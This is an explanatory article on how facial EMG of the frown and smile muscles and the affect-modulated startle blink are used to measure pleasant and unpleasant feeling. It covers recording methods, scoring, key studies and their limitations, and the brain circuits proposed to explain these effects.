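# Facial muscle activity and the startle blink as measures of pleasant and unpleasant feeling

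## What do facial muscles and the startle blink measure?

Researchers use facial electromyography (facial EMG) and the startle blink to estimate whether a person is in a pleasant or an unpleasant state. Facial EMG records electrical activity in facial muscles through electrodes on the skin. The startle blink is a reflex response to a sudden stimulus, usually a loud noise, and researchers record it in the same way, from the muscle around the eye. Both methods belong to psychophysiology, the study of mental states through bodily signals. Blascovich, Mendes and colleagues (2011) give the main reasons for using such methods in their handbook, *Social Psychophysiology for Social and Personality Psychology*. A bodily recording runs continuously during an experience, without interrupting the person with a questionnaire, and it may pick up reactions that people cannot report or would rather not.

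### Valence and arousal

Valence and arousal are the two dimensions of feeling that matter here. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state or stimulus is. Arousal is how activated or calm a state is, whether pleasant or unpleasant. According to Penn State's textbook chapter *How many dimensions underlie physiological measures?*, the psychologist James Russell in 1980 and David Watson and Auke Tellegen in 1985 showed that a small number of dimensions can summarize people's descriptions of their feelings.

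Terror and elation are both high in arousal. Both make the heart pound and the palms sweat, but terror is very unpleasant and elation very pleasant. Boredom and contentment are both low in arousal, and they too differ in valence. Even a perfect measure of arousal therefore couldn't distinguish the two states in either pair. A day spent swinging between terror and boredom could leave the same record as one spent swinging between elation and contentment. To tell these days apart, a researcher needs a signal that moves in opposite directions for pleasant and unpleasant states.

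### The muscles, the blink and two signals of arousal

The corrugator (*corrugator supercilii*) lies above the inner end of each eyebrow and draws the brows together in a frown. Researchers expect its activity to rise when something unpleasant happens and fall when something pleasant does. The zygomaticus (*zygomaticus major*) runs through the cheek and pulls up the corner of the mouth in a smile, so they expect its activity to rise with pleasant events. Either muscle can be active without visibly moving the face. The bursts of activity often last only a second or two, and Blascovich and colleagues point out that many participants make no noticeable expression during an entire session.

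The experimenter provokes the startle blink with a startle probe, typically a burst of white noise lasting a twentieth of a second at about 105 decibels, roughly as loud as a power mower at close range. Some participants have pulled off their headphones mid-session. Most people blink at such a noise whatever they are feeling, so whether they blink reveals little about valence. Researchers instead measure the size of the blink, which they expect to be larger when the person is looking at something unpleasant and smaller when it is something pleasant. This change is called affect-modulated startle, and the usual explanation is that an unpleasant state primes the body's defensive reflexes.

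Skin conductance and heart rate are older measures that serve as comparisons. A skin conductance response is a brief rise in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweat gland activity. Researchers often use it to measure fear, but strong positive emotion, attention and deception can also produce it. Heart rate changes with both emotion and the body's physical needs. A person giving a speech breathes and stands differently, which can alter heart rate without any change in feeling.

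### The picture-viewing task

Blascovich and colleagues call it nearly pointless to judge a participant's mood from five minutes of facial EMG at rest, because nothing links the activity to a known event. Researchers therefore present events of known character and compare the responses. Some use a threat-of-shock task, in which participants may receive a mild electric shock during some periods but not others. The picture-viewing task is more common for studying both pleasant and unpleasant states.

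The pictures usually come from the International Affective Picture System, a standardized collection with published average ratings of valence and arousal. Pleasant pictures include erotic couples, food and adventure sports; unpleasant ones include mutilated bodies and attacking animals; neutral ones show household objects or plain faces. In *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states* (Miranda, Duschek and Mata, 2025), the pleasant pictures had average published ratings of 7.08 for valence and 5.73 for arousal; the neutral pictures, 5.28 and 2.84; and the unpleasant pictures, 1.91 and 6.03. Because the pleasant and unpleasant pictures were about equally arousing, a difference between responses to them is hard to attribute to arousal. A difference between responses to unpleasant and neutral pictures could reflect valence, arousal or both.

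Kaye, Bradford and Curtin, in *Psychometric properties of startle and corrugator response in NPU, affective picture viewing*, used a typical version. Each participant saw 36 pictures in mixed order, twelve from each category. Each picture stayed on the screen for six seconds, with 14 to 20 seconds between pictures. For eight of the twelve pictures in each category, a startle probe sounded three, four or five seconds after the picture appeared. More probes sounded between pictures. Three probes at the start gave the blink time to settle, and the researchers did not analyze them. Five of the twelve pleasant pictures were erotic, chosen to strengthen the effect on the blink. The task took about 17 minutes. Participants then went through the pictures again on a tablet and rated the valence and arousal of each on nine-point scales.

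Miranda and colleagues kept the six-second exposure but showed 45 pictures, grouped by category, with probes on nine of the fifteen in each.

The startle blink is hard to combine with facial EMG because the reaction to a loud noise obscures the faint activity in the brow and cheek. One solution is to measure the facial muscles on separate trials with no noise probe. Kaye and colleagues instead measured corrugator activity between one and three seconds after the picture appeared, before the earliest probe.

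### From electrode to score

Laboratories follow two main sets of published guidelines. Alan Fridlund and John Cacioppo wrote *Guidelines for human electromyographic research* (1986), drawing on a questionnaire sent to more than 100 investigators. Terry Blumenthal and colleagues wrote *Guidelines for human startle eyeblink electromyographic studies* (2005), a committee report in the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *Guidelines Papers*.

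When a nerve makes a muscle contract, the muscle fibers produce small electrical changes, some of which reach the skin. To record them, the experimenter cleans and lightly abrades the skin, then attaches two small gel-filled electrodes about a centimeter apart over each muscle. For the corrugator, the first electrode goes just above the eyebrow, directly over the inner corner of the eye, and the second goes beside it. For the zygomaticus, the first goes 2.5 centimeters from the corner of the mouth on a line toward the small hollow in front of the ear, and the second goes a centimeter further along that line. For the blink, the first goes just under the lower eyelid, below the pupil, and the second goes beside it.

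Experimenters rarely tell participants that they are studying facial expressions, because people who know this may smile or hold back a smile in response. They call the electrodes "sensors" and may add dummy ones on the neck. At the end, they ask the participant to smile and frown on purpose, which should give a signal above 100 microvolts (µV, millionths of a volt). This check is useful because anatomy varies. One study found no corrugator in 18 percent of cadavers.

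**Amplification and filtering.** The raw signal can range from less than one microvolt to more than 1,000, according to the University of Arizona lecture slides *A bit more Cardiovascular Psychophysiology and then… Electromyography* (2011), which recommend amplifying it 1,000 to 20,000 times. Filters then remove frequencies outside the range of muscle activity, commonly keeping those from about 10 or 30 hertz up to 500. Electrical wiring causes interference within that range, at 50 or 60 hertz. Good shielding is a better remedy than filtering out the interference, which also removes some real muscle activity. A recording needs at least two samples per cycle of the highest frequency in it, so the computer must sample the signal at least 1,000 times a second, as Ravaja, Cowley and Torniainen explain in *A short review and primer on electromyography in human computer interaction applications*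 (2016).

**Rectification and smoothing.** The signal swings above and below zero, so its average is close to zero however hard the muscle works. Rectification makes every negative value positive. For example, readings of −4, +3, −5 and +4 µV average −0.5 µV before rectification and 4 µV after it. Smoothing then replaces the jagged result with something like a running average.

A fully relaxed muscle would be electrically silent, but participants in a laboratory are seldom fully relaxed, so researchers subtract a baseline. For facial EMG, they usually subtract the average activity in the second or so before the picture appears from the activity while it is on the screen. For the blink, they find the peak of the smoothed signal between about 20 and 150 milliseconds after the noise and subtract the level just before the noise.

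Blumenthal and colleagues did not prescribe one way of measuring the blink. In *Filters for optimal smoothing of acoustic and electric blink reflex EMG responses*, van Boxtel (2010) surveyed 100 studies and found that 94 measured peak height and six measured the total area under the curve. Area is the better measure in principle because it reflects all the muscle activity in the blink. With enough smoothing, though, peak height accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in area for blinks set off by noise, so the choice made little difference for those blinks.

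**Averaging and the modulation score.** The researcher averages the responses within each picture category. Some probes produce no blink, and most researchers count these as zero. If seven blinks average 80 µV and an eighth probe produces nothing, the average is 70 µV with the zero and 80 µV without it. The last step gives the modulation score:

*modulation score = average response to pleasant or unpleasant pictures − average response to neutral pictures*

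The table works through one imaginary participant. The figures are illustrative, though of a realistic size, and all are in microvolts.

| Pictures | Corrugator before picture | Corrugator during picture | Change | Corrugator modulation score | Average blink (peak minus baseline) | Blink modulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 | – | 80 | – |
| Unpleasant | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | 87 | +7 |
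| Pleasant | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 77 | −3 |

Corrugator activity rises by 1.0 µV during unpleasant pictures and by 0.1 µV during neutral ones, so the modulation score is +0.9 µV. For the blink, a single probe during an unpleasant picture might give a peak of 93 µV over a baseline of 4 µV, a response of 89 µV. The average across all probes in the unpleasant category is 87 µV, which is 7 µV more than the neutral average. That difference is small compared with the averages themselves, and smaller than the 10 µV difference that one missing blink made in the example above.

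Microvolts are also awkward for comparing people. In one study that Blascovich and colleagues cite, the most responsive participants had blinks 30 to 45 times as large as the least responsive. Someone whose blinks were a tenth the size of those in the table would have a modulation score of 0.7 µV instead of 7, although both people's blinks grew by just under 9 percent. One remedy is to report percentages. Another, which Kaye and colleagues used alongside raw scores, is to rescale each response by the person's own average and spread:

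*standardized response = 50 + 10 × (response − person's mean) ÷ person's standard deviation*

Facial EMG has the same problem, since age, sex and the exact position of the electrodes affect the size of the signal. Even so, 68 of the 100 studies reviewed in *Standardization of facial electromyographic responses* (van Boxtel and van der Graaff, 2024) reported differences in microvolts, while 12 used percentages. Van Boxtel and van der Graaff argue for percentages. When they rescored recordings from 354 adolescents watching happy film clips, zygomaticus activity correlated positively with reported feeling using percentages, but negatively using differences. Fridlund and Cacioppo had recommended no single score, and suggested that researchers who correct their data also publish the uncorrected analysis.

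### What a reading is compared with

Researchers can't interpret a score in microvolts as a measure of pleasantness until they have compared it with something else. For example, a woman who was once badly bitten by a dog might look at a photograph of a large dog that most people rate as pleasant. She feels sudden fear, but she thinks the fear is silly and rates the picture as neutral. Her corrugator activity rises, which matches her fear, a feeling nobody else can observe, but doesn't match her own rating or the picture's usual one.

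Studies often move between these comparisons with little comment. The modulation score relies on the usual rating, because researchers use published averages to classify pictures as pleasant or unpleasant for everyone. Kaye and colleagues and Miranda and colleagues both collected participants' own ratings, which come closer to what each person felt. The choice of comparison can change how a recording is interpreted. When a video game player's character dies, zygomaticus activity tends to rise and corrugator activity to fall. Ravaja and colleagues conclude that the muscles do not reflect the player's inner state at that moment, since losing was probably unpleasant. That conclusion relies on how losing usually feels. A player who found the death funny would produce the same recording, so the obvious way to find out how players felt is to ask them.

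Researchers usually compare these measures with self-report because only the person has direct access to the feeling. But self-report is imprecise. In both picture studies, people gave their ratings after the task, so the ratings depended partly on memory or on a second look. A nine-point scale is also coarse, and people use it differently. These errors lower the agreement between muscle activity and self-report even if muscle activity follows the feeling exactly.

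People may also distort their answers. In a 1997 study by Eric Vanman and colleagues, white Americans imagined working with a Black or a white partner. They reported warmer feelings about the Black partners, but their zygomaticus activity was higher for the white partners and their corrugator activity was higher for the Black ones. Blascovich and colleagues, Vanman among them, take this as a sign that the participants were more prejudiced than they admitted. They may well be right, and they cite later work in which such recordings predicted discriminatory behavior. But much of the evidence that zygomaticus activity indicates pleasant feeling is that it rises when people later report pleasant feelings. A researcher who relies on reports to interpret the recordings needs further evidence before trusting a recording over a report. Behavior can provide some, but a measure that predicts how people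 act may reflect a habit or an intention instead of a feeling.

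## How closely do the frown and smile muscles follow pleasantness?

In *Electromyographic activity over facial muscle regions* (1986), Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues reported that facial muscle activity differed between pleasant and unpleasant stimuli, and between mild and moderate ones. Social psychologists had traditionally thought that bodily recordings could show how aroused people were, but not whether they felt good or bad. The researchers recorded facial EMG from 16 people in a pilot study with slides and tones, then from 28 people in a main experiment with slides of scenes. None of the material was more than moderately pleasant or unpleasant. Judges who watched videotapes of the pilot participants could not tell whether the stimuli were pleasant or unpleasant, or mild or moderate, and the videotapes from the main experiment showed no obvious expressions of emotion.

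Electrodes can therefore detect signs of pleasant or unpleasant feeling that an observer misses. In 1993, Peter Lang and colleagues found a similar pattern when people viewed a wider range of pictures. But separating two groups of pictures by the average muscle activity they produce is much easier than following one person's feelings from moment to moment.

Some political scientists doubt that facial EMG measures emotion, because it often correlates poorly with what people report. To test whether it does, one group pooled recordings of 585 people, made in a university laboratory and at public events in the Netherlands. The participants saw or heard 98 items, including standard affective pictures, photographs of party leaders and videos about political issues. An item's valence correlated −0.77 with corrugator activity and 0.50 with zygomaticus activity. These correlations must describe averages,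 because the differences in the second-by-second recordings were small. Compared with neutral items, unpleasant ones raised corrugator activity by 0.18 standard deviations and pleasant ones lowered it by 0.20.

The group also tested how much the results depended on cleaning the data. In the raw recordings of 102 participants, a picture of a tumor produced 43 percent more corrugator activity than a picture of a baby. Removing stretches that human coders flagged as faulty halved the difference, though it remained clear. The zygomaticus difference became statistically significant only after the researchers also capped extreme values.

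### Why the frown muscle does better

Larsen, Norris and Cacioppo (2003), in *Effects of positive and negative affect on electromyographic activity over zygomaticus major*, recorded both muscles while 68 women looked at pictures, listened to sounds and read words. Valence had a stronger linear effect on the corrugator (the frown muscle) than on the zygomaticus (the smile muscle). A linear effect means that each step from very unpleasant toward very pleasant changes muscle activity by about the same amount and in the same direction.

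The women also reported their positive and negative reactions separately. This matters because a rating in the middle of a single scale is ambiguous. Someone who feels nothing might choose it, and so might someone who feels both happy and sad at a farewell party. With separate ratings, the researchers could estimate what each kind of feeling does to a muscle. They found that positive and negative feelings have reciprocal effects on the corrugator, which means that one lowers its activity and the other raises it. A simple version of this relationship is:

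*corrugator activity = neutral level − a × positive feeling + b × negative feeling*

Activity in the zygomaticus, the smile muscle, rises with positive feeling, but negative feeling does not lower it correspondingly.

Readings from either muscle can be ambiguous. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings can cancel out in the corrugator, so the guest at the farewell party produces the same reading as someone who is bored by it. A low zygomaticus reading may mean that the person feels neutral or bad, perhaps partly because a muscle's activity can fall below baseline only if the muscle was slightly tense to begin with. Even the corrugator's fall isn't very dependable. Kaye and colleagues found that it responded only weakly to pleasant pictures.

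### The curved response of the smile muscle

Another problem with the zygomaticus is that very unpleasant stimuli can make it more active. In the pooled political recordings, pleasant items raised its activity by 0.14 standard deviations compared with neutral ones, and unpleasant items raised it by 0.03. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* (Gjoreski et al., 2022) describes the relationship between zygomaticus activity and valence as V-shaped. Activity was lowest around neutral and rose toward both ends of the scale, while corrugator activity fell steadily as valence increased.

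Some rises in zygomaticus activity are probably grimaces. *Effects of disliked music on psychophysiology* (2023) cites several experiments in which dissonant music, which listeners rated as unpleasant, produced more zygomaticus activity than consonant music. The listeners may have been tensing their faces in distress. Electrodes on the cheek can also pick up activity from neighboring muscles, including some that people use to express disgust. Kloostra, Beulen and colleagues recorded both muscles for *Corrugator activity reflects integrated simulation and multifaceted evaluation when processing affective language* (2026) but reported results only for the corrugator, partly for this reason.

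Whatever the cause, the curve makes a small rise in zygomaticus activity hard to interpret. A person whose activity rises by 0.4 µV may be looking at a picture of a pleasant landscape or of a mutilated body. A researcher who knows which picture was on the screen can usually guess whether the feeling was pleasant, but much of the information about valence then comes from the picture.

Mild pleasure may also produce little activity in the zygomaticus, the smile muscle. *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease* (2016) found that, across patients and healthy people, zygomaticus activity was higher for exciting pleasant pictures than for calm pleasant ones. A measure with this pattern will register elation more readily than contentment. In *Perceiving emotions in visual stimuli* (2020), 27 people looked at photographs of positive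 and negative facial expressions. Zygomaticus activity was higher for the positive ones, but the data were only 1.43 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none, which is very weak evidence.

### How the brain controls the upper and lower face

A common explanation for the difference between the two muscles is that the brain controls the upper and lower face differently. The nerve cells that drive the facial muscles sit in the facial nucleus, a cluster in the brainstem. Separate groups of these cells control different parts of the face and receive signals from several areas of the cortex.

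Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes two broad routes by which the brain controls the face. Commands for voluntary movements come from the primary motor cortex and a neighboring premotor area. Involuntary emotional expressions depend more on deep brain structures such as the amygdala and hypothalamus. The amygdala also acts through the cingulate motor cortex, an area on the inner surface of each hemisphere that sends signals directly to the facial nucleus. Adolphs writes that in primates the lower facial muscles are under considerably more voluntary control, while the upper ones are more engaged during genuine emotions.

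This could explain why the smile muscle is more open to social use. Every culture has display rules, conventions about what feelings to show and when. A shop assistant smiles at a rude customer, and a child at a disappointing present. Both smiles raise zygomaticus activity without pleasure. *Unobservable Facial Actions and Emotion* (1992) reports that facial EMG varies with how social a stimulus is, as well as with its valence and intensity. People can also frown on purpose, so the corrugator has the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

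The anatomical evidence is less clear-cut than this explanation suggests. Medical students traditionally learn that both hemispheres control the upper face, while mainly the opposite hemisphere controls the lower face. A stroke in the left hemisphere should therefore weaken the right side of the mouth but spare the forehead, because the right hemisphere can compensate. Wongwandee and Hongdusit (2025), in *Analysis of Upper Facial Weakness in Central Facial Palsy Following Acute Ischemic Stroke*, checked this in 108 patients at a hospital in Thailand. Of the 92 with facial weakness, 70 (76 percent) had some weakness in the upper face. It was usually milder than the weakness around the mouth, and the sensitive grading system may have counted some normal asymmetry as weakness. Still, this kind of stroke seems to weaken the upper face less than the lower face, rather than spare it entirely.

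A study of macaques also casts doubt on a sharp division between emotional and voluntary control. Winrich Freiwald and colleagues recorded brain activity in two monkeys while the animals chewed, made threatening faces or smacked their lips, a friendly signal. All the regions took part in all the gestures, though each worked on its own timescale, according to Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions*. The researchers had expected the areas on the inner surface of the brain to specialize in emotional expressions. A comment in The Transmitter's *Some facial expressions are less reflexive than previously thought* calls the old distinction between the two kinds of control "likely artificial."

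The anatomy therefore makes it plausible that the corrugator is the better guide to feeling, but the main evidence is still the recordings. Larsen and colleagues cautiously described their results as consistent with "speculations" based on the neurophysiology of the face.

### Effort, speech and mimicry

People also frown and smile for reasons that have little to do with how pleasant their feelings are. Charles Darwin noted in 1872 that people frown when they meet a difficulty in a train of thought. This makes corrugator recordings from demanding tasks hard to interpret, because someone enjoying a hard puzzle may frown much like someone annoyed by it. *Escalating frustration* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which errors in cognitive tasks raised corrugator activity. Those studies don't show how much of the rise comes from effort, because a mistake is both unpleasant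 and a reason to concentrate harder.

Speech moves both the mouth and the brow. *Botulinum Toxin Treatment for Depression* (2023) describes research suggesting that pronouncing the German vowel U contracts the frown muscles. Readers in that research also judged stories with many U words more negatively. If the finding is right, speaking can change the muscle measurements and perhaps the feeling itself.

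Mimicry is harder to rule out, because many experiments use photographs of faces. In *Facial mimicry and the mirror neuron system* (2012), 20 people looked at happy, sad, angry and neutral faces. Their corrugator activity rose by 0.50 µV for angry faces and 0.32 µV for sad ones, and fell by 0.31 µV for happy ones. Zygomaticus activity rose for happy faces. Viewers would produce these readings whether they were copying the expressions or finding the angry faces unpleasant and the happy ones pleasant.

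To separate them, a researcher needs cases in which the observer dislikes a display of pleasant emotion, such as a rival's smile, or likes a display of unpleasant emotion. Kloostra and colleagues tried to create such cases with written stories.

### Frowning at the feelings of good and bad people

Reading the word "angry" tends to raise corrugator activity, and reading "happy" tends to lower it. A common explanation is that readers understand an emotion partly by simulating it, briefly reproducing a little of it in their own bodies. But readers also evaluate what happens. If a character who has mistreated his dogs is then happy about an expensive new watch, a reader may simulate his happiness and resent it at the same time.

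In three earlier studies, Kloostra's group had found that readers frowned more when a good character was unhappy than when a good character was happy, but found no difference for bad characters. The researchers suspected that two influences were canceling each other out, because simulating a bad character's feelings should make readers frown more when the character is frustrated, while a sense of justice should make them frown more when the character is happy.

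The 2026 study was designed to strengthen the sense of justice so that the pattern would reverse. Sixty Dutch students read 64 short stories. In each one, the main character did something good or bad, and the reader rated this from "very bad" to "very good." The story then described the character as happy or frustrated (or something similar) and finally gave the reason for the feeling.

As expected, readers frowned much more at bad behavior than at good behavior. But the reversal did not appear in the group as a whole. Readers still frowned more at a bad character's frustration than at that character's happiness, although the difference was smaller than for good characters.

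A little arithmetic shows how the two influences could combine. Suppose that simulation adds the same amount of frowning for every character, and that the sense of justice adds to it for good characters and subtracts from it for bad ones:

*difference for a good character = simulation + justice*

*difference for a bad character = simulation − justice*

The table applies this to the results. The first two columns of numbers show how much more readers frowned at negative events than at positive ones, in percentage points of each reader's baseline. The last two give the values the equations imply.

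| Point in the story | Good character | Bad character | Implied simulation | Implied justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The emotion ("happy" or "frustrated") | 22.7 | 11.3 | about 17 | about 6 |
| The reason for it | 39.0 | 3.9 | about 21 | about 18 |

On these assumptions, the small difference of 3.9 points at the end of the stories about bad characters is what remains after two much larger influences partly cancel. A researcher who saw only that difference might conclude that readers hardly cared. But the assumptions are rough, and the "simulation" figure probably includes other things. Kloostra and colleagues suggest that readers may feel some empathy even for people who behave badly, which would also make them frown at a bad character's frustration. They also suspect that stopping to rate the behavior pulled readers out of the story and weakened the reaction that the rating was supposed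 to strengthen.

The readers' fairness ratings showed a much clearer pattern than their muscle activity. For good characters, readers later rated bad outcomes 3.5 points less fair than good outcomes on a seven-point scale. For bad characters, they rated bad outcomes 2.9 points fairer. Corrugator activity showed this reversal only in the readers who cared most about justice, and only once they had learned the reason for the character's feeling. That analysis was exploratory and used a new questionnaire, so it needs repeating. But the difference between the ratings and the recordings suggests that corrugator activity does not reliably show what someone thinks of an event, even when the opinion is strong.

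### A failure to detect frustration

In an experiment by Eben and colleagues, participants reported an unpleasant feeling, but it did not show in the activity of either muscle. The researchers repeated an earlier study of frustration and added facial EMG. Thirty-two participants tried to win two-euro coins by quickly indicating which way some arrows pointed. Each coin was divided into four parts, and participants had to earn between one and four of them. At any stage, they could be told that they had been too slow and lose the chance of winning. Most of these losses were set in advance.

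Participants said that being blocked was more frustrating when they were closer to the coin and when they had done more work for it. Yet neither corrugator activity (p = 0.15) nor zygomaticus activity (p = 0.84) differed reliably between wins and blocked attempts. Average zygomaticus activity was slightly higher after wins, but only because of a few participants.

Eben and colleagues think their sample was probably too small. They had chosen its size to detect a medium-sized difference in behavior, and differences in facial EMG may be smaller. The way they processed the signal may also have hidden a difference. The equipment removed frequencies below 100 hertz, and a later filter removed those above 200, which left much less of the signal than laboratories usually keep. The researchers also discarded unusually large responses, some of which could have been real frowns or smiles.

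The frustration may have been weak or brief. Participants were blocked about twice as often as they won, so they had many chances to get used to it, and they rated their frustration only at the end, while looking at pictures of the situations. An earlier gambling study found more corrugator activity after losses. The failure to detect frustration here therefore doesn't show that the muscles are insensitive to it in general, but it does show that a flat recording is weak evidence that someone isn't frustrated.

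### Differences between people

In the pooled political recordings, women had lower corrugator activity than men during pleasant items, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers knew of no explanation for this. They found no reliable sex difference for unpleasant items, and none in zygomaticus activity. If women's brows relax more in response to pleasant things, Larsen and colleagues' all-female sample may have made the corrugator seem to follow pleasantness slightly more closely than it would in a mixed group.

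People also differ in how they interpret the same event. In *Corrugator Muscle Responses Are Associated With Individual Differences in Positivity-Negativity Bias*, Neta, Norris and Whalen (2009) studied this with surprised faces, which are ambiguous because a surprise can be good or bad. They asked students to call angry, happy and surprised faces positive or negative. The analysis covered 30 students. Nearly all of them agreed about the angry and happy faces, but not about the surprised ones. The half with the more negative outlook called 81 percent of the surprised faces negative, compared with 53 percent for the other half.

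Students who more often called surprised faces negative tended to have higher corrugator activity when they saw them. The correlation was modest (r = 0.36), so the students' ratings accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in their muscle activity. It was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided one. Skin conductance did not differ between the two halves of the group, so a difference in arousal is an unlikely explanation.

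But when a student called one surprised face positive and another negative, corrugator activity was about the same for both. Neta and colleagues conclude that this activity reflected a person's general bias rather than the rating on a particular trial. Alternatively, the forced choice between "positive" and "negative" may have been a poor record of what the students felt about each face, since someone torn between the two answers may pick either.

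The researchers invited everyone back a year later, and 19 students came. Their ratings of surprised faces were fairly consistent with the first session (r = 0.72), but the EMG recordings no longer showed any significant effects, even for the angry and happy faces. The missing effects may be due to chance, since so few people returned, and facial responses to familiar pictures also tend to weaken over time.

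## Why does the startle blink grow in unpleasant states and shrink in pleasant ones?

The first evidence that a feeling can change the size of a startle reflex came from rats. In 1951, Brown and colleagues tested 30 rats, 15 of which they had fear-conditioned over four consecutive days. In fear conditioning, an experimenter pairs a harmless signal with something painful, usually an electric shock, until the animal fears the signal. The researchers then played the same sudden loud noise to all the rats and measured how high each one jumped. The fear-conditioned rats jumped higher, as Walla (2026) recounts in *The Walla Emotion Model (WEM)*.

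In 1988, Scott Vrana, Ellen Spence and Peter Lang sounded bursts of noise while people looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. According to *Physiological Measures of Emotion*, another chapter of the Penn State textbook, people in this study and a later one blinked harder during pictures of things like mutilations and snakes than during pictures of erotica, food and children. Brown's group thought of fear as a drive that would energize whatever the animal was about to do, but a general drive can't explain this difference. The pleasant and unpleasant pictures were equally arousing, as Lissek (2004) points out, so such a drive should have enlarged the blink during both.

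Vrana's group was not quite the first to try this with people. Walla credits Simons and Zelson with showing that pleasant pictures reduce the blink. In their 1999 chapter *Affect and the Startle Reflex*, Bradley, Cuthbert and Lang described the effect as highly replicable, which they called relatively rare in psychology.

### From the ear to the eyelid

The startle reflex is fast because its pathway is short. Deuter, in *The startle response in psychophysiological research*, describes a circuit with only a few synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, all in the brainstem. Researchers have traced it mainly in rats:

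1. Nerve cells in the inner ear pass the signal to the cochlear root neurons, a small group of unusually large cells. *Origin and function of short-latency inputs to the neural substrates* describes these as the first cells in the rodent brainstem to receive it.
2. The cochlear root neurons send it to the caudal pontine reticular nucleus, a relay in the lower part of the brainstem.
3. The relay excites motor neurons, which make muscles contract all over the body. For the blink, the motor neurons are in the facial nucleus, the same cluster that drives the frown and smile muscles, and the muscle is the ring around the eye.

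A rat's neck muscles respond about six milliseconds after the noise and its hind legs after about eight, according to Gómez-Nieto, Hormigo and López (2020), in *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment*. In people, the contraction begins after roughly 30 to 50 milliseconds, which is too soon for anyone to consider what the noise means. A feeling already present when the noise arrives can still affect the blink, because other parts of the brain make the relay more or less responsive in advance.

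Fear strengthens the startle reflex through the amygdala. In a fear-conditioned animal, the amygdala's lateral nucleus links the signal with the shock. The lateral nucleus connects to the central nucleus, which sends signals to the startle relay, as *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain* explains. Walla cites experiments in which damage to the amygdala impaired fear's ability to strengthen startle. The route can work quickly. In *Temporal Specificity of Fear Conditioning*, Davis, Schlesinger and Sorenson (1989) gave rats 30 pairings of a light with a half-second shock. In tests two to four days later, the light sometimes enlarged the startle reflex within 50 milliseconds of coming on.

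The evidence on pleasant states is thinner. The nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in reward, appears to inhibit the startle relay, and Walla reports that damage to it removes the weakening of startle by pleasant signals. To study this weakening in rats, the researchers behind *Decreased Reward Sensitivity in Rats from the Fischer344 Strain* (2012) used the smell of orange oil. They measured startle with the smell present, spent five days pairing the smell with a reward, and then measured startle again:

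*pleasure-attenuated startle (%) = 100 − 100 × (startle after training ÷ startle before training)*

A rat whose startle fell from 200 units to 150 would score 25 percent. Startle also falls as animals get used to a repeated noise, so the score is hard to interpret without a comparison group that smelled the oil but never learned to link it with a reward.

Safety can also weaken startle. In *Infralimbic cortex activity is required for the expression but not the acquisition* (2020), rats learned that a light meant no shock was coming. They later startled less when the light was on, while untrained rats did not. A smaller reflex may therefore come from relief or the absence of a threat, rather than from pleasure in the ordinary sense.

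Much of this wiring is still only an inference for humans. Researchers can't damage a volunteer's amygdala to see what happens to the blink, and a brain scan that shows the amygdala active during an enlarged startle doesn't prove that it caused the enlargement. The behavior itself does occur in people. *Appetitive vs. Aversive conditioning in humans* (2015) asked participants to skip breakfast and then taught them that one geometric shape went with a mildly painful shock, another with chocolate or pretzels, and a third with nothing. Compared with the third shape, the shock shape enlarged the startle response and the food shape reduced it. Skin conductance responses rose for both, as expected of a measure of arousal.

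### Motivational priming

In *A Motivational Analysis of Emotion* (1992), Peter Lang, Margaret Bradley and Bruce Cuthbert proposed that two brain systems organize emotional reactions. The defensive system handles threats, and the appetitive system handles things worth approaching, such as food and sex. Each system makes its own reactions easier to trigger and opposing reactions harder to trigger. Blinking at a loud noise protects the eye, so it is a defensive reaction. The noise therefore triggers a larger blink in someone looking at a snarling dog, who is already partly prepared to defend himself, and a smaller blink in someone looking at an erotic picture, who is prepared to do something else. Researchers call this account motivational priming.

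This account differs from Brown's idea of a general drive because the direction of the change depends on the kind of reflex. A reflex that belongs to the appetitive system should grow in pleasant states. According to *Effect of Emotional Picture Viewing on Voluntary Eyeblinks* (2014), a reflex that belongs to neither the appetitive nor the defensive system should not change.

On this account, the blink measures readiness to defend oneself or to approach, and it reflects valence only because unpleasant states usually go with defense. Anger complicates this because it is unpleasant but often moves people toward its target. The dissertation *Toward an Understanding of the Emotion-modulated Startle Eyeblink Reflex* sets out the rival predictions that angering pictures should enlarge the blink if it depends on unpleasantness, but reduce it if it depends on readiness to approach. Sadness raises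 a similar problem, because a grieving person may feel terrible without being ready to fight or flee.

Some evidence suggests that approach affects the blink in its own right. *No consistent startle modulation by reward* (2021) cites work in which people who were more sensitive to reward showed a larger drop in the blink during pleasant pictures. In another experiment it cites, leaning forward, a posture that goes with approach, changed how pleasant pictures affected the blink. But the paper's own experiment, which used wins and losses of small amounts of money, found no consistent effect of reward on the blink.

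### Could it be attention?

The main rival to motivational priming explains these changes by attention. People blink harder at a noise when they are listening for it and less hard when they are concentrating on something they can see. An interesting picture should therefore shrink the blink by leaving less attention for the noise, which would explain the smaller blinks during pleasant pictures without reference to pleasure. But a photograph of a mutilated body is also hard to ignore, and it enlarges the blink. A defender of the attention account could reply that people recoil from such pictures and so hear the noise more clearly.

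Changing the startle probe can test whether attention explains the pattern. If pleasant pictures draw attention toward vision and unpleasant ones push it away, a startling flash of light should reverse the usual pattern, with larger blinks during pleasant pictures. Bradley, Cuthbert and Lang made this kind of comparison in 1990. *In the face of anger* (Dunning, Auriemmo and colleagues, 2010) reports that the usual pattern held for noises, flashes and touches.

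Attention still affects the blink, and it can act together with unpleasant feeling. In *Startle Reflex Modification*, Haerich used air puffs and noises and told people which to attend to. To make the situation unpleasant for one group, he changed only the description of the air puff. In the neutral group, blinks were larger in response to the attended stimulus. The other group showed the same effect, and their blinks were also larger overall.

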